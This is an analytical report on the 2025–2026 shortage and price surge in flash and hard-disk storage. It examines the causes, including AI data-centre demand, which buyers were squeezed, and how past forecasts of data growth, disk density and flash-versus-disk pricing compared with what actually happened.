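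A cloud company short of disks could reasonably buy SSDs when they cost four or five times as much per terabyte, though at 18 times or more it would do so only for data that needed the speed. Buyers switching from disks to SSDs probably helped start the rise in flash prices, but this switching can't easily explain why prices kept rising once flash had become so expensive.

### Flash turns down and disks stay tight

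Flash prices seem to have stopped rising in November 2026, after about 18 months of increases. Flash suppliers said they still had demand but could no longer raise prices, according to *NAND prices face pressure as end demand freezes in 4Q26* (Han, 2026). At the start of October, *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (Evertiq, 2026) still reported TrendForce's forecast of a 15–20% rise for the quarter.

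Chinese cloud companies caused much of the change. Evertiq's *NAND flash prices set to fall in 2027* (2026) reports that they were short of GPUs, held large stocks of storage, and were competing fiercely on the price of AI services. They cut their SSD orders for 2027 by more than American cloud companies increased theirs. Makers of phones and PCs were also buying less flash, partly because they were putting less storage in each device to save money.

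Spot prices, which buyers pay for immediate delivery, fell first, dropping about 20% within a few weeks (TechSpot, *NAND flash prices fell 20% in the last two weeks*, 2026). By 23 November, a 512-gigabit (64-gigabyte) piece of flash cost $13.79 (권, *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족*, 2026). That is about $215 a terabyte, still three times the average for all flash in 2025.

Flash will probably stay expensive for some time, even if its price falls. *TrendForce：预计到2027年第四季度 NAND平均售价将较今年第四季度累计下降20%—25%* (东方财富网, 1 December 2026) reports a TrendForce forecast that the average price of NAND flash will fall by 20–25% between the fourth quarter of 2026 and the fourth quarter of 2027. After the increases of 2026, the price would still be around two and a half to three times its level at the end of 2025.

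The sudden turn looks like an example of Monroe's Law, since customers with full warehouses cut their orders just as supply was growing. But the GPU shortage could explain it instead, because a company that can't get processors has less use for the SSDs that go with them, even if it hadn't ordered too many.

Disk makers have not reported a similar turn. In late October, Seagate forecast revenue of about $4.8 billion for the current quarter, 13% more than in the previous quarter. In late November, Loynds (2026) warned in *Hard Drive Prices Have More Than Doubled* that disruption to helium plants in the Middle East could make disks even scarcer, because makers fill their large drives with helium.

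Disk customers have also signed longer contracts, which should make double ordering riskier than it was in 2021. A company that has committed to buy can't simply cancel when another supplier delivers first. But the contracts don't prevent stockpiling, and a customer whose plans change may ask to renegotiate. The disk makers' order books will be better evidence of real demand once customers have honored their orders through a downturn.

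### Paying more for less capacity

IDC tracks sales of external storage systems, the cabinets of drives that companies such as Dell, Huawei and NetApp sell to organisations that run their own data centres. IDC reports that the price per gigabyte rose from roughly $0.29 in the first quarter of 2026 to $0.39 in the second. It expects spending on these systems to grow by 22.8% in 2026, from $35.3 billion to $43.4 billion, but the capacity shipped to fall.

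Dividing revenue by price gives an estimated capacity of about 32 exabytes for the systems sold in the first quarter and about 26.5 for those sold in the second, a drop of roughly a sixth. IDC rounds its prices, so the true drop could be a few percentage points larger or smaller.

The first-quarter revenue in that calculation depends on which IDC page is right. *Worldwide External Enterprise Storage Systems Market Grows 33.6%* (Yezhkova and Seminara, 2026), IDC's September release, gives first-quarter growth of 28.7%, while the October page gives 22.7%. The release also puts first-half revenue at $29.6 billion, "up 28.2%" from $15.3 billion, which can't be right. A 28.2% increase would give $19.6 billion, and subtracting second-quarter revenue from that implies first-quarter growth of about 22.7%, which supports the October figure.

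Capacity shipped can fall even if these organisations store as much data as before, or more. They may be filling the space they already have, keeping old systems running for longer, or renting more storage from cloud companies, whose demand IDC counts separately.

### Why prices rose so much

Growth in data centre demand was large enough to cause the flash shortage. TechInsights put data centres' flash demand at 286 exabytes in 2025, and Sozinov cites a TrendForce forecast that demand for enterprise SSDs would grow by more than 80% in 2026. That would add about 230 exabytes. TrendForce's *NAND Flash Supply Growth to Outpace Demand in 2027* (2026) attributes nearly 40% of flash demand to phones and notebooks, and forecasts that in 2026 phone production will fall by 15–20% and notebook shipments by about 10%. Those declines would free only 40 to 80 exabytes.

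Net demand would therefore grow by 150 to 190 exabytes, or 15 to 19% of 2025's output. The flash market grew by only about 12% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, which leaves a gap of 3 to 7%. TrendForce estimates the 2026 shortfall at 4 to 5%. If data centre demand had stayed flat, there would have been a surplus.

AI accounts for only part of that demand. Training and running AI made up 45% of data centre flash in 2025, according to TechInsights. TrendForce expects total server shipments to grow by 17% in 2026, and many of those servers do work other than AI. But it attributes most of the growth in SSD demand to AI services, and no other use of data centres is known to have grown nearly as fast.

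Production cuts in 2022 and 2023 also contributed to the shortage. Sozinov reports that SanDisk's flash capacity is about 30% below its 2022 peak, after a cut of about 560,000 wafers a month. These figures probably describe the whole industry, since YMTC makes about 16% of the world's flash from around 200,000 wafers a month. At that rate, all flash makers together would use about 1.25 million wafers a month, down from about 1.8 million before the cut, which is a fall of about 30%.

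If so, restoring about an eighth of the lost capacity would have covered a 5% shortfall, or somewhat more if the retired lines were old and put less data on each wafer. Makers had good reasons to close the lines at the time. TrendForce says that years of unstable prices have made suppliers cautious about investing, and that they planned to spend mostly on upgrading existing lines in 2026.

Factory space was the next constraint. Companies that made both DRAM and flash gave priority to DRAM, which was even scarcer and more profitable, so AI demand also limited the supply of flash.

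Even together, these causes don't easily explain the size of the price increase. In 2011, losing about 30% of disk output for a quarter roughly doubled disk prices. In 2026, flash prices rose by a factor of 3.4 to 4 with a shortfall of 4–5%. The two cases aren't strictly comparable, because flash prices have always swung more than disk prices. The 2026 shortfall may also have been measured after high prices had driven many buyers away, in which case it understates what the shortage would have been at the old price.

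Early buying probably explains some of the rest. Yezhkova and Seminara think customers were buying early to avoid further price increases, and replacing old systems they had kept while spending on AI servers. The large stocks at Chinese cloud companies suggest that they had also bought early. Nobody has published an estimate of how much flash customers bought early. If the amount was large, demand in 2027 should be unusually weak even where AI use keeps growing.

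The disk makers' accounts are the best evidence on pricing power. Seagate's revenue for July to September 2026 was 61% higher than a year earlier, while its cost of sales rose by only 13% (鲍, 2026, *希捷科技Q1财季营收同比增长61%，自由现金流、毛利率齐创纪录新高*). Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after those costs, rose from 39.4% to 57.3%. At the old margin and the new costs, Seagate's price would have been about $13.50 a terabyte instead of $19, so the higher margin accounts for roughly 30% of the price.

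Part of that could come from better products, since Seagate was selling more of its newest and largest drives. High margins also don't prove that makers are holding back supply. When output can't rise quickly, prices rise until enough buyers drop out, even in a competitive market.

Seagate generated $1.48 billion in free cash flow in that quarter, seven times what it spent on equipment and buildings. From the March 2027 quarter, it plans to use 75% of its free cash flow for dividends and share buybacks. Seagate is not trying to end the shortage by making more drives, but Toshiba is. Toshiba has a tenth of the market and could undercut the other two makers if it chose to. Pricing power seems to have made disks more expensive than they needed to be, though it would have raised prices much less without the surge in orders.

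### Who went short

Price increases varied greatly between buyers.

| Product | Period | Price increase |
|---|---|---|
| WD disks, average per terabyte | year to Q3 2026 | 28% |
| 20 TB retail disk (Kretzschmar) | November 2024 to November 2026 | 120% |
| 30 TB data centre disk (VDURA) | year to August 2026 | 146% |
| 256 GB SSD, contract price (Sozinov) | year to Q3 2026 | 303% |
| 30 TB data centre SSD (VDURA) | year to August 2026 | 553% |

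The first row mostly shows what large cloud companies pay under contract, and the next two are closer to what everyone else pays. Customers without long-term contracts have to buy at spot prices, according to Tom's Hardware, so some pay even more than VDURA's disk price.

The increase has reversed years of falling prices for home users. Kretzschmar paid $18 a terabyte for a 10-terabyte drive in November 2018 and $14.29 a terabyte for a 14-terabyte drive in 2021. The 20-terabyte drive on sale in November 2026 cost $27.50 a terabyte, over 50% more than the 2018 price. Small SSDs also became more expensive. Sozinov found a one-terabyte Samsung drive at $237 that had once sold for about $59, and reported that some PC makers were fitting smaller SSDs in mainstream models.

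Ordinary buyers are also getting a smaller share of the disks. heise reports that nearline drives rose from 83% to 87% of Seagate's disk sales in a year, and that by July 2026 data centres were taking about 90% of the exabytes it shipped. If these figures are comparable, the share left for other customers fell from 17% to 10%. Seagate's total shipments almost certainly didn't grow by the 70% needed over that time for those customers to receive as much as before.

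Smaller companies have less bargaining power and fewer alternatives than cloud companies. IDC says enterprise buyers pay high market prices because they lack the multiyear agreements that the largest cloud companies have. In the second quarter of 2026, revenue from storage systems costing under $25,000 fell 14.6%, while revenue from those costing over $250,000 rose 90.6%. IDC links the increase to AI projects.

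That comparison exaggerates the difference between small and large buyers, though. When prices rise by a third, a $20,000 system costs nearly $27,000 and moves out of the cheapest group, even if the same customer buys it. A $200,000 system likewise moves into the most expensive group.

The shortages also affect people who don't buy drives. Many everyday devices store their software on small, older types of flash chips that earn chipmakers little money. In *NOR Flash and SLC NAND production are under threat*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reports that chipmakers are shifting production from these chips to more profitable products, which could leave manufacturers of ordinary electronics short of a cheap but essential part.

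This rationing affects many people but frees up relatively little storage. The external storage systems sold in the second quarter of 2026 held about 26.5 exabytes, equal to about 5% of the disk capacity that makers now ship in a quarter. Cloud companies already buy most disks, so they can't get much more by outbidding other buyers. If their demand keeps growing, they will soon depend almost entirely on how much capacity makers can add.

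### Did AI demand outpace storage?

Orders for disks exceeded output at the going price. One sign is a lead time of more than a year, although customers could have lengthened it by placing duplicate orders. Stronger evidence is that Seagate's customers offered to pay above their contract price for extra capacity. This account doesn't directly show that makers refused orders, and it comes from Seagate's chief executive, who has an interest in describing strong demand. But it is consistent with the sharp rise in the company's revenue per terabyte.

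Flash fits this first meaning less well. TrendForce estimated a shortfall for 2026, but according to IDC's October page, buyers can generally obtain memory chips if they accept the price. Flash makers responded mainly by raising prices, far enough to shorten the queue. The same pressure produced mainly a waiting list for disks, because disk makers had promised much of their output in contracts and could raise prices only gradually.

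The second meaning requires the cost per terabyte to rise for years. Flash prices rose for about 18 months and have started to fall, so flash doesn't meet this test, although buyers may still pay three times the old price in 2027. Disks are closer to meeting it. Their contract prices had risen for five quarters in a row when TechNews reported on them in 2026, and Seagate expects to keep raising its margins until at least the middle of 2027. If it does, disk prices will have been rising for more than two years. Average prices were falling again within about two years of the 2011 floods, but in that case the lost factories came back into production, while WD and Seagate now have no plans to build new ones.

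There is little sign that a lack of storage limits what AI developers can build, which is the third and most serious meaning. No AI developer seems to have said publicly that it delayed a model or trained on less data because it couldn't get enough drives, but this is weak evidence because companies may prefer not to disclose such problems. Meta came closest in July 2026, when it said that storage bottlenecks remained one of the main causes of idle GPUs, but it was describing slow access to data, and it fixed much of the problem with software.

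The Chinese cloud companies are a more useful case because they ran out of GPUs while holding large stocks of SSDs. For them, at least, processors were a tighter limit than storage.

American cloud companies kept buying despite the prices. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) projected that major cloud companies' capital spending would rise by 98% in 2026 and that DRAM and flash together would take 47% of it. It didn't give a separate figure for flash. According to IT之家's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026), TrendForce forecast in November that flash revenue would rise 29% to $419.3 billion in 2027, and DRAM revenue 69% to $1,153 billion. Those growth rates imply that flash made up about a third of combined flash and DRAM revenue in 2026. If cloud companies split their memory spending the same way, flash takes about 15% of their capital spending.

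The 15% figure is hard to reconcile with Meta's remark that storage costs are negligible beside GPU costs. The remark may reflect older prices, or Meta may need less flash than the average cloud company. If the figure is roughly right, the price of flash could limit AI developers before a lack of drives does. A company with a fixed budget would have to buy fewer GPUs, and its staff might describe the result as a shortage of computing power.

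Developers have also adapted to limited memory. TrendForce says that demand for KV caches ran into the limited supply of memory in the first half of 2026, and that NVIDIA and Google responded by developing methods to compress the caches. Meta and others built servers that give GPUs access to more memory. These measures took engineering time and some computing, which drive counts and prices per terabyte would not include.

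## Past forecasts checked against what happened

Storage forecasters have tended to underestimate how much data the world would create. They have also overestimated how much capacity manufacturers would ship, how fast disks would improve and how quickly flash would replace them. None of the forecasts below gave a date for the shortage that began in 2025.

Many of the forecasts checked here come from IDC, whose first count of the world's data was *The Expanding Digital Universe* (Gantz, Reinsel and colleagues, 2007). In *After Hard Drives*, Kryder and Kim (2009) forecast what a disk would hold and cost in 2020. theCUBE Research's *QLC Flash HAMRs HDD*, a 2021 paper from a firm then called Wikibon, forecast when flash would become as cheap as disk. In a talk from Western Digital, Landsman (2025) expected flash to stay much more expensive than disk. DSHR's Blog (2016) reports a forecast of drive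 sizes by the research firm TrendFocus.

The last column divides the forecast by the outcome, so a number above 1 means the forecast was too high.

| Forecast | Made | Predicted | Happened | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gantz and colleagues: data created in 2010 | 2007 | 988 EB | 1,227 EB | 0.8 |
| EMC, from IDC: data created in 2020 | 2012 | 40 ZB | 64 ZB | 0.6 |
| Reinsel and colleagues: data created in 2025 | 2018 | 175 ZB | about 218 ZB | 0.8 |
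| Reinsel and colleagues: storage shipped, 2018–2025 | 2018 | over 22 ZB | about 14 ZB | 1.6 |
| StorageNewsletter, from IDC: installed base in 2023 | 2019 | 11.7 ZB | 9–10 ZB | 1.2–1.3 |
| Kryder and Kim: two-platter 2.5-inch disk in 2020 | 2009 | 40 TB | about 2 TB | 20 |
| Kryder and Kim: disk price per terabyte in 2020 | 2009 | $1 | $19 | 0.05 |
| *Future Web Growth and its Consequences for Web Search Architectures*: largest disk in 2026 | 2013 | 3,070 TB | 44 TB | 70 |
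| *Snowmass 2013 Computing Frontier Storage and Data Management*: years for disk capacity per dollar to double | 2013 | 4 | about 5 | 0.8 |
| The same: flash price as a multiple of disk in 2023 | 2013 | 3 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| Disk industry roadmap: years until HAMR drives | 2014 | 3 | 10 | 0.3 |
| TrendFocus: largest disk in 2020 | 2016 | 20 TB | 20 TB | 1.0 |
| theCUBE Research: flash price as a multiple of disk in 2026 | 2021 | 1 | 18.6 | 0.05 |
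| Landsman: the same multiple, up to 2030 | 2025 | 6 | 18.6 in August 2026 | 0.3 so far |

These are well-known forecasts, not a random sample, and people may remember bold ones better than cautious ones.

### Data created: forecasts too low

In 2007, IDC expected the data created each year to grow from 161 exabytes in 2006 to 988 in 2010. IDC later revised the 2010 figure to 1,227 exabytes "based on actuals".

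IDC repeatedly raised its forecast of data volume in 2020, but the forecast was still too low. Slides from EMC give it as 40 zettabytes, 14% more than the previous forecast, which implies an earlier figure of about 35. IDC later raised it to 44. Statista puts the 2020 total at 64.2 zettabytes.

The pandemic explains only part of the error. A 2012 release from EMC implies that the world created 2.8 zettabytes of data that year. At the 39% annual growth needed to reach the forecast 40 zettabytes by 2020, the total for 2018 would have been about 21 zettabytes. IDC's figure for 2018 was 33 zettabytes, 60% higher. Either data grew faster than IDC expected, or IDC started counting more of it.

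For 2025, Reinsel and colleagues forecast 175 zettabytes. The rate that IDC's chief executive gave in 2026 comes to about 218.

Datanami's *Global DataSphere to Hit 175 Zettabytes by 2025, IDC Says* reported the 2018 forecast as growth of 61% a year. At that rate, the 33 zettabytes of 2018 would have become about 925 by 2025. The correct rate is

(175 / 33)^(1/7) − 1 = 27%,

which is also the rate in IDC's paper. Two years of growth at 27% come to 61%, which may be how the mistake arose. Datanami also says the industry would ship 42 zettabytes of storage, where IDC's paper says 22.

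IDC supplies both the forecasts and most of the outcome figures, and nobody else has counted the same quantity, so the ratios show how far IDC's later estimates differ from its earlier ones.

### Storage: forecasts too high

IDC said in a 2018 paper that storage makers would have to ship over 22 zettabytes from 2018 to 2025 "to keep up with storage demands". Estimated shipments for that period total about 14 zettabytes.

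| | IDC's forecast | Estimated shipments | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disk | 13.0 ZB | 8.6 ZB | 1.5 |
| Flash | 5.7 ZB | 4.9 ZB | 1.2 |
| Tape and everything else | 3.3 ZB | about 0.4 ZB | 8 |
| Total | 22 ZB | about 14 ZB | 1.6 |

The disk total adds up the yearly figures given earlier, five of which are trend estimates. The flash total uses IBM's figures from 2021 onwards. theCUBE Research puts 2020 flash shipments at 435 exabytes and past growth at 35% a year, which gives rough figures for 2018 and 2019. The last row counts only tape, without compression. Makers probably shipped more disk in 2021 than the trend estimate, but an extra half zettabyte would only lower the overall ratio to about 1.5.

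The slump of 2022 and 2023 explains only part of the error. IDC had expected makers to ship more than 6.9 zettabytes from 2018 to 2021, before the slump, but they shipped about 5.3.

IDC underestimated how much data would be created and overestimated how much storage would be shipped. If data grew steadily between the published totals, its forecast implied about 3.1 bytes of new storage for every 100 bytes of data created, but makers shipped only about 1.7. Applying IDC's ratio to the true amount of data in 2025 would have overestimated shipments by even more.

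One likely reason is that disks nearly stopped getting cheaper after 2020, so buyers had less reason to keep more data. IDC's paper doesn't include its price assumptions.

IDC was more accurate about the split between storage media. It expected disks to make up over 80% of the capacity shipped to data centres and other business sites by the end of 2025. If data centres took about 85% of that year's disk capacity, they received about 1,400 exabytes of disk and 286 exabytes of flash, so disk made up 83% of the total.

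IDC's forecast of an 11.7-zettabyte installed base in 2023 is harder to check, because IDC has not published the actual figure. Adding up seven years of shipments gives about 10 zettabytes. If Toshiba's figure for 2025 describes the installed base, the 2023 figure was closer to 9. By either estimate, IDC's forecast was too high. Its forecast for 2025 in the 2018 paper was also too high. It implied a world total of up to 17 zettabytes, while the actual total was probably between 10 and 13.

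### The storage gap arrived without a shortage

In 2007, IDC predicted that the data created that year would exceed available storage for the first time, with 255 exabytes of data and 246 exabytes of storage. A year later, Gantz and colleagues reported that this had happened.

IDC didn't present this as an actual shortage. "If you had a run on the bank, you'd be in trouble," IDC's John Gantz told Redmond Channel Partner (2007). A bank can operate for decades without enough cash to repay every depositor at once, and storage can likewise work without enough room to keep all data at once.

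In 2014, EMC correctly forecast that storage would hold less than 15% of the digital universe by 2020. Even all the storage installed as of 2021 could have held only 12% of the data created in 2020. But disk prices had fallen quickly over the previous eight years, so a buyer who had stocked up on disks because of the forecast would have lost money.

Seagate based its warning for 2020 only on data worth storing, which it put at about 13 zettabytes. IDC later estimated that people kept at most 1.3 zettabytes of the data created that year. Seagate's figure may come from IDC's 2012 study. According to EMC, IDC expected in that study that over 13,000 exabytes (13 zettabytes) of the data in 2020 would be valuable "if it is tagged and analyzed". But only 3% of the potentially useful data was tagged in 2012, and few people will pay to store data just because somebody might analyse it one day.

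### Disk density and price

Kryder and Kim assumed that disk density would keep growing by 40% a year. At that rate, a two-platter 2.5-inch drive would hold about 40 terabytes in 2020 and cost about $40. The capacity is 40 terabytes in the study's abstract but 14 in *What Comes After Hard Drives?* (2009), a press account of the study. In 2020, 2.5-inch drives held about one terabyte per platter, and disk storage cost an average of $19 a terabyte. Drives therefore held about a twentieth of the forecast capacity, at about 20 times the forecast price per terabyte.

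By 2014, the forecast of 20 terabytes per platter by 2020 was already clearly wrong. The Register (2014) reported that 2.5-inch drives held about 500 gigabytes per platter. Density would have had to grow by 85% a year to reach the forecast level.

However, Kryder and Kim's main conclusion was correct. They compared disks with 13 newer kinds of memory and concluded that any solid-state technology would struggle to match disk on cost in 2020. Flash still cost about seven times as much as disk that year. Flash had started out so much more expensive that their conclusion held despite a huge error in the disk forecast.

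*Future Web Growth and its Consequences for Web Search Architectures* made an even larger error by extending a trend. It started from a 3-terabyte disk in 2011, assumed that capacity would double every 18 months, and predicted disks of over 300 exabytes by 2050. On that trend, a disk would hold about 3,070 terabytes in 2026, but Seagate's largest holds 44 because capacity doubled only about every four years. The paper used 31 years of disk data to forecast 39 years ahead, yet it justified its population forecast by arguing that 70 years of data could reasonably support a 10-year forecast.

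The Snowmass report, published the same year, was far more accurate. It said the 30-year run of exponential growth in disk capacity per dollar was "almost certainly over" and suggested planning for a doubling time of about four years. On IBM's average prices, the doubling time has been about five years. The report considered both the trend, which was still ambiguous in its own purchase records, and what had sustained it. It found that consumers were buying fewer disks and that bits were close to the limit of magnetic stability.

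They also thought flash might fall from ten times the price of disk to about three times within ten years. By IBM's averages, flash cost 3.1 times as much as disk in 2023. The forecast was this close partly by luck, because flash prices were at the bottom of a slump that year. By 2025, flash was back to nearly five times the price of disk.

How accurate David Rosenthal's forecast of disk prices looks depends on when it is checked. In 2014, he compared the industry's roadmap, which had prices falling by 20% a year, with his own less optimistic rate of 10% (DSHR's Blog, 2016). IBM's average price then fell by 18% a year until 2020, close to the industry's rate, and Rosenthal called his pessimism "perhaps futile" (DSHR's Blog, 2020). But prices then almost stopped falling, and the average decline from 2014 to 2025 was 12% a year, closer to his rate.

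In *Moore's Law Scaling Realities for Storage Components*, an IBM talk with data up to 2016, Fontana, Decad and Biskeborn also warned early that disk density had grown by only 14% a year over eight years and that this growth was slowing further. Density grew by an average of 8.5% a year from 2012 to 2025.

### HAMR: always about three years away

Expectations for heat-assisted recording changed several times before Seagate launched its first large-scale product.

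The Snowmass report cited industry experts' view that no new technology would bring the next jump in disk capacity much before 2020. A year later, the disk industry's roadmap, which theCUBE Research reproduces, showed HAMR arriving in 2017 and density improving by 30% a year. In 2016, a post quoted in *Dr. Pangloss loves technology roadmaps* (DSHR's Blog, 2016) predicted that HAMR and other new technologies would arrive within three years and that storage would then "not only keep up with but exceed demand". By 2021, after five years of delays at Seagate, theCUBE Research thought HAMR was unlikely to reach the market.

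Seagate unveiled its HAMR platform in January 2024, with drives of 30 terabytes or more, according to Slashdot's *30TB Hard Drives Are Nearly Here*. That was seven years later than the roadmap had forecast and three years after theCUBE Research had given up on the technology.

TrendFocus correctly forecast 20-terabyte drives by 2020 because it expected makers to reach that capacity with shingled recording, which already worked. TechTarget's *30 TB PCIe 4.0 SSDs, 20 TB HDDs push storage limits* confirms that hard drives reached 20 terabytes. Seagate had also promised that capacity by 2020, but it wrongly expected to get there with heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR).

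Plans have continued to slip since the launch. Horizon Technology reports that Seagate once planned 40-terabyte drives for 2024 or 2025 and drives of over 50 terabytes for 2025 or 2026. Seagate reached 44 terabytes in 2026 and now expects 50 in 2028. Toshiba expected to pass 40 terabytes by 2026, but its largest drive on sale that year held 28.

### Flash against disk

theCUBE Research found that SSDs had fallen from 36.9 times the price of disk per terabyte in 2013 to 5.8 times in 2020. It used Wright's law, under which costs fall as cumulative production grows, to project equal prices in 2026. In August 2026, a large SSD cost 18.6 times as much as a disk of the same size.

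The shortage made the error much bigger but didn't cause it. Had the multiple fallen steadily from 5.8 to 1 over six years, it would have been about 1.3 in 2025. It was already 7 in August 2025, before most of the price rises.

Part of the problem was that theCUBE Research measured disk makers' experience by the number of drives they made. That number was falling, so the firm saw little room for disks to improve, but buyers pay for terabytes, and the industry kept making more of those. In the firm's example, a maker would have to produce 865 million HAMR drives before they cost less than ordinary ones, and another 865 million to break even. The whole industry made only 122 million drives of all kinds in 2023, yet Seagate has since moved much of its production to HAMR while its profit margin rose.

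The paper's starting point also looks wrong. It put 2020 disk shipments at 410 exabytes, slightly less than flash, and treated this as proof that flash had overtaken disk. But IBM's figures imply that makers shipped about 375 exabytes of disk in 2012, and the trend suggests about 930 for 2020. theCUBE Research expected disk shipments to fall quickly after 2025, but by the third quarter of 2026 makers were shipping at a rate of 2.1 zettabytes a year, about a quarter more than in 2025.

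The forecast was right that the number of drives would keep falling. Its figures imply a fall of 14% a year, from about 254 million in 2020 to about 162 million in 2023, but the actual decline was steeper.

Gartner made a less extreme forecast. According to Blocks & Files, Gartner expected SSDs for businesses and data centres to make up 35% of the combined disk and SSD capacity shipped by 2026. The share will be about 20% if data centres' demand for flash grows by 80% this year, as TrendForce forecast for their SSDs, and disk shipments continue at their current rate.

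Landsman's forecast was wrong in the opposite direction. In August 2025, he said SSDs cost about six times as much as disks per terabyte and still would in 2030. Based on Western Digital's own prices from early 2026, the multiple was about 26. It could return to six by 2030, but nothing in his forecast suggested such a large swing. He did question in his slides whether the market could build enough SSDs "at reasonable price", and in 2026 it couldn't. theCUBE Research had dismissed the idea that the world couldn't build enough flash factories as a "myth".

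In 2023, Shawn Rosemarin, an executive at Pure Storage, which sells all-flash systems, told Blocks & Files that nobody would sell new hard disks after 2028, mainly because electricity was becoming expensive and scarce. He thought that replacing disks with flash could cut storage power use by 80 or 90%. A study by Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon researchers found that in Microsoft's data centres, running a rack of SSDs produced about four times the emissions per terabyte of running a rack of disks, according to DSHR's Blog. Pure designs its own flash modules, which may do better than ordinary SSDs, but the finding weakens the general argument that flash saves power.

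### Forecasts that nobody can score

Pure's prediction is also hard to test because its staff have worded it in different ways:

- Its chief executive told CRN's *Pure Storage CEO On Why There Won’t Be Any Hard Disks* that he didn't expect "any hard disk sold in five years".
- Leworthy, in *Data Center of Future Is All-Flash*, wrote that by 2028 practically no new disk systems would be sold for enterprise data centres.
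- heise online's *Pure Storage* quotes the chief executive as saying that all disks would have disappeared from corporate networks by 2028.

Suppose that in 2028 cloud companies buy two zettabytes of disk storage, while other companies buy none but keep their old drives running. The first and third predictions would be wrong, and the second would be right if "enterprise" excludes cloud companies. The first already looks almost certain to fail, because some of Seagate's customers have agreements that run to 2030.

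EMC's 2010 warning has a similar problem because it can be read in two ways. EMC said that the world was creating 35% more information than it could store and that "this number" would rise to over 60% within several years. By 2013, storage could hold a third of the data. If "this number" means how far the data exceeded storage capacity, as a percentage of that capacity, it had reached 200%. If it means the share of data that could not be stored, it had reached 67%. Both are over 60%, so the forecast was correct on either reading, but 60% was far too low on the first and nearly exact on the second.

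In 2014, Rosenthal projected that by 2020 disks would cost 130 to 300 times as much as they would have if Kryder's law had continued. Whether he was right depends on the rate of decline used for the trend. If prices had halved every year from $100 a terabyte in 2010, the trend price in 2020 would have been about 1/195 of the actual price, which fits his projection. With a 40% annual fall, the actual price was only about 31 times the trend, well below his range.

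### Do sponsors' interests predict the errors?

Commercial interests explain the direction of some errors. Disk makers were too optimistic about disk density and HAMR, and Pure looks far too optimistic about flash. IDC's forecast of the world's storage needs was too high, which suited its sponsor, Seagate.

But other errors went against the sponsor's interest or had no obvious connection with it. EMC and Seagate would have benefited from exaggerated forecasts of data growth, but the forecasts they paid for were too low. Landsman's forecast understated how expensive flash would become, though a higher figure would have helped Western Digital sell disks. IDC's forecast of the installed base was too high, in a report that IDC sells itself. Two university researchers with no commercial interest made the biggest error in the table.

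The forecasting method seems to matter more. The worst forecasts compounded a past rate of improvement over many years. An error of 20 percentage points in a yearly rate becomes very large after a decade. TrendFocus looked only four years ahead and relied on technology that already worked. The Snowmass physicists had good reason to avoid optimism because they had to buy storage with a limited budget, but they also examined why disks had been getting cheaper.

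### Who foresaw the 2025 shortage?

The storage-gap warnings are weak evidence that anyone foresaw the shortage, even though what they predicted sounds similar. By their measure, the gap existed every year from 2007, including 2022 and 2023, when makers had more capacity than they could sell. IDC's claim about how much makers "must" ship was no better as a warning, because shipments fell further behind that amount for years while disks kept getting cheaper.

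Analysts who forecast shipments came close to the right numbers but did not predict a shortage. Aaron Rakers of Wells Fargo, cited by Horizon Technology, forecast that disk capacity shipped would grow by 19% a year through 2027. Applied to the 2024 total, that rate gives 1,570 exabytes for 2025, within 5% of the actual figure. But when factories are close to full, production limits shipments and customers may want far more, so an accurate shipment forecast can miss a shortage completely.

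Disk makers also underestimated the price rises. In 2025, Western Digital projected that shipments of both disks and data centre SSDs would grow by a little over 20% a year, according to DSHR's Blog. A year later, TrendForce expected demand for those SSDs to grow by more than 80% in 2026. MarketBeat reports that in May 2026, with the shortage well under way, a Western Digital executive expected year-on-year rises in prices per terabyte to stay below 10% in every quarter of 2026. In the third quarter, prices were 28% higher than a year earlier.

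Some people foresaw parts of the shortage. The Snowmass physicists and Rosenthal expected disks to improve slowly, and that slow improvement left makers less able to meet a surge in demand with denser drives. In 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, Rosemarin warned that existing projections of data growth "were based on what we knew" and might be far too low, because AI would generate so much video and audio. He was probably right that AI would upset the projections, but he expected customers to respond by giving up disks, and they instead ordered more than the makers could supply.

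## Current forecasts and surveys of buyers

In most forecasts from 2026, disk shipments or demand grow by 18 to 30% a year, compared with an average of 12% since 2012. Over four years, 18% annual growth would nearly double demand and 30% would nearly triple it.

### What makers and analysts expect

Western Digital has raised its forecast for growth in demand for disk capacity since AI demand surged. In February 2025 it expected 15% a year, or up to 23% with AI, according to its *AI Doesn’t End at Compute—It Compounds as Data*. A year later it expected 25%. In May 2026 its finance chief suggested that the rate might end up "starting with a three", according to MarketBeat's *Western Digital Sees AI-Driven HDD Demand Surge, Targets 40TB-100TB+ Drives*.

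Seagate's figure is also about 25%, but it describes what the company can supply, so it doesn't show how much more customers would have bought.

Dolphin Research tries to estimate that missing demand in *被看衰的HDD，凭什么成了AI 的“数据终点站”？* (虎嗅网, 2026). It puts growth in nearline demand at 40–50% a year and in supply at 30–35%, with a shortfall of about 300 exabytes in 2026. Parameter attributes the same growth rates to the bank Morgan Stanley, which was recommending shares in Seagate and WD, so the two estimates are probably not independent.

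The growth rates explain only part of the 300-exabyte gap. Data centres received about 1,400 exabytes of disk in 2025. At the midpoint of each growth range, demand in 2026 would be 2,030 exabytes and supply 1,855, a shortfall of 175. The gap would reach 300 only if customers had already needed about 85 exabytes more than they received in 2025. That is plausible, since some were waiting a year for drives, but duplicate orders could account for part of the 85.

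The makers' guidance roughly fits IDC's forecast, cited by Kaese, that the world will need nearly 20 zettabytes of storage in 2029. If disk shipments grow by 25% a year after 2026, flash shipments by 12%, and every device lasts five years, the installed base will reach about 20 zettabytes by the end of 2029. WD cites IDC's storage data in its publications, so the guidance and the forecast may share some assumptions.

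### How much of the growth is AI

The storage analyst Tom Coughlin expects manufacturers to ship about 2,017 exabytes of disk storage in 2026, 23% more than in 2025. This looks realistic because they were already shipping at an annual rate of about 2,100 exabytes in the third quarter. According to Horizon Technology, Coughlin attributes 363 exabytes (18%) of the 2026 total to AI and expects AI's share to reach 43% in 2028 and 58% in 2030.

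Horizon doesn't explain how Coughlin separates AI demand from the rest. Without the AI part, 2026 shipments would be 1,654 exabytes, almost the same as the 1,645 that makers shipped in 2025. This may be a coincidence, or Coughlin may treat 2025 as the baseline and count nearly all growth since then as AI demand.

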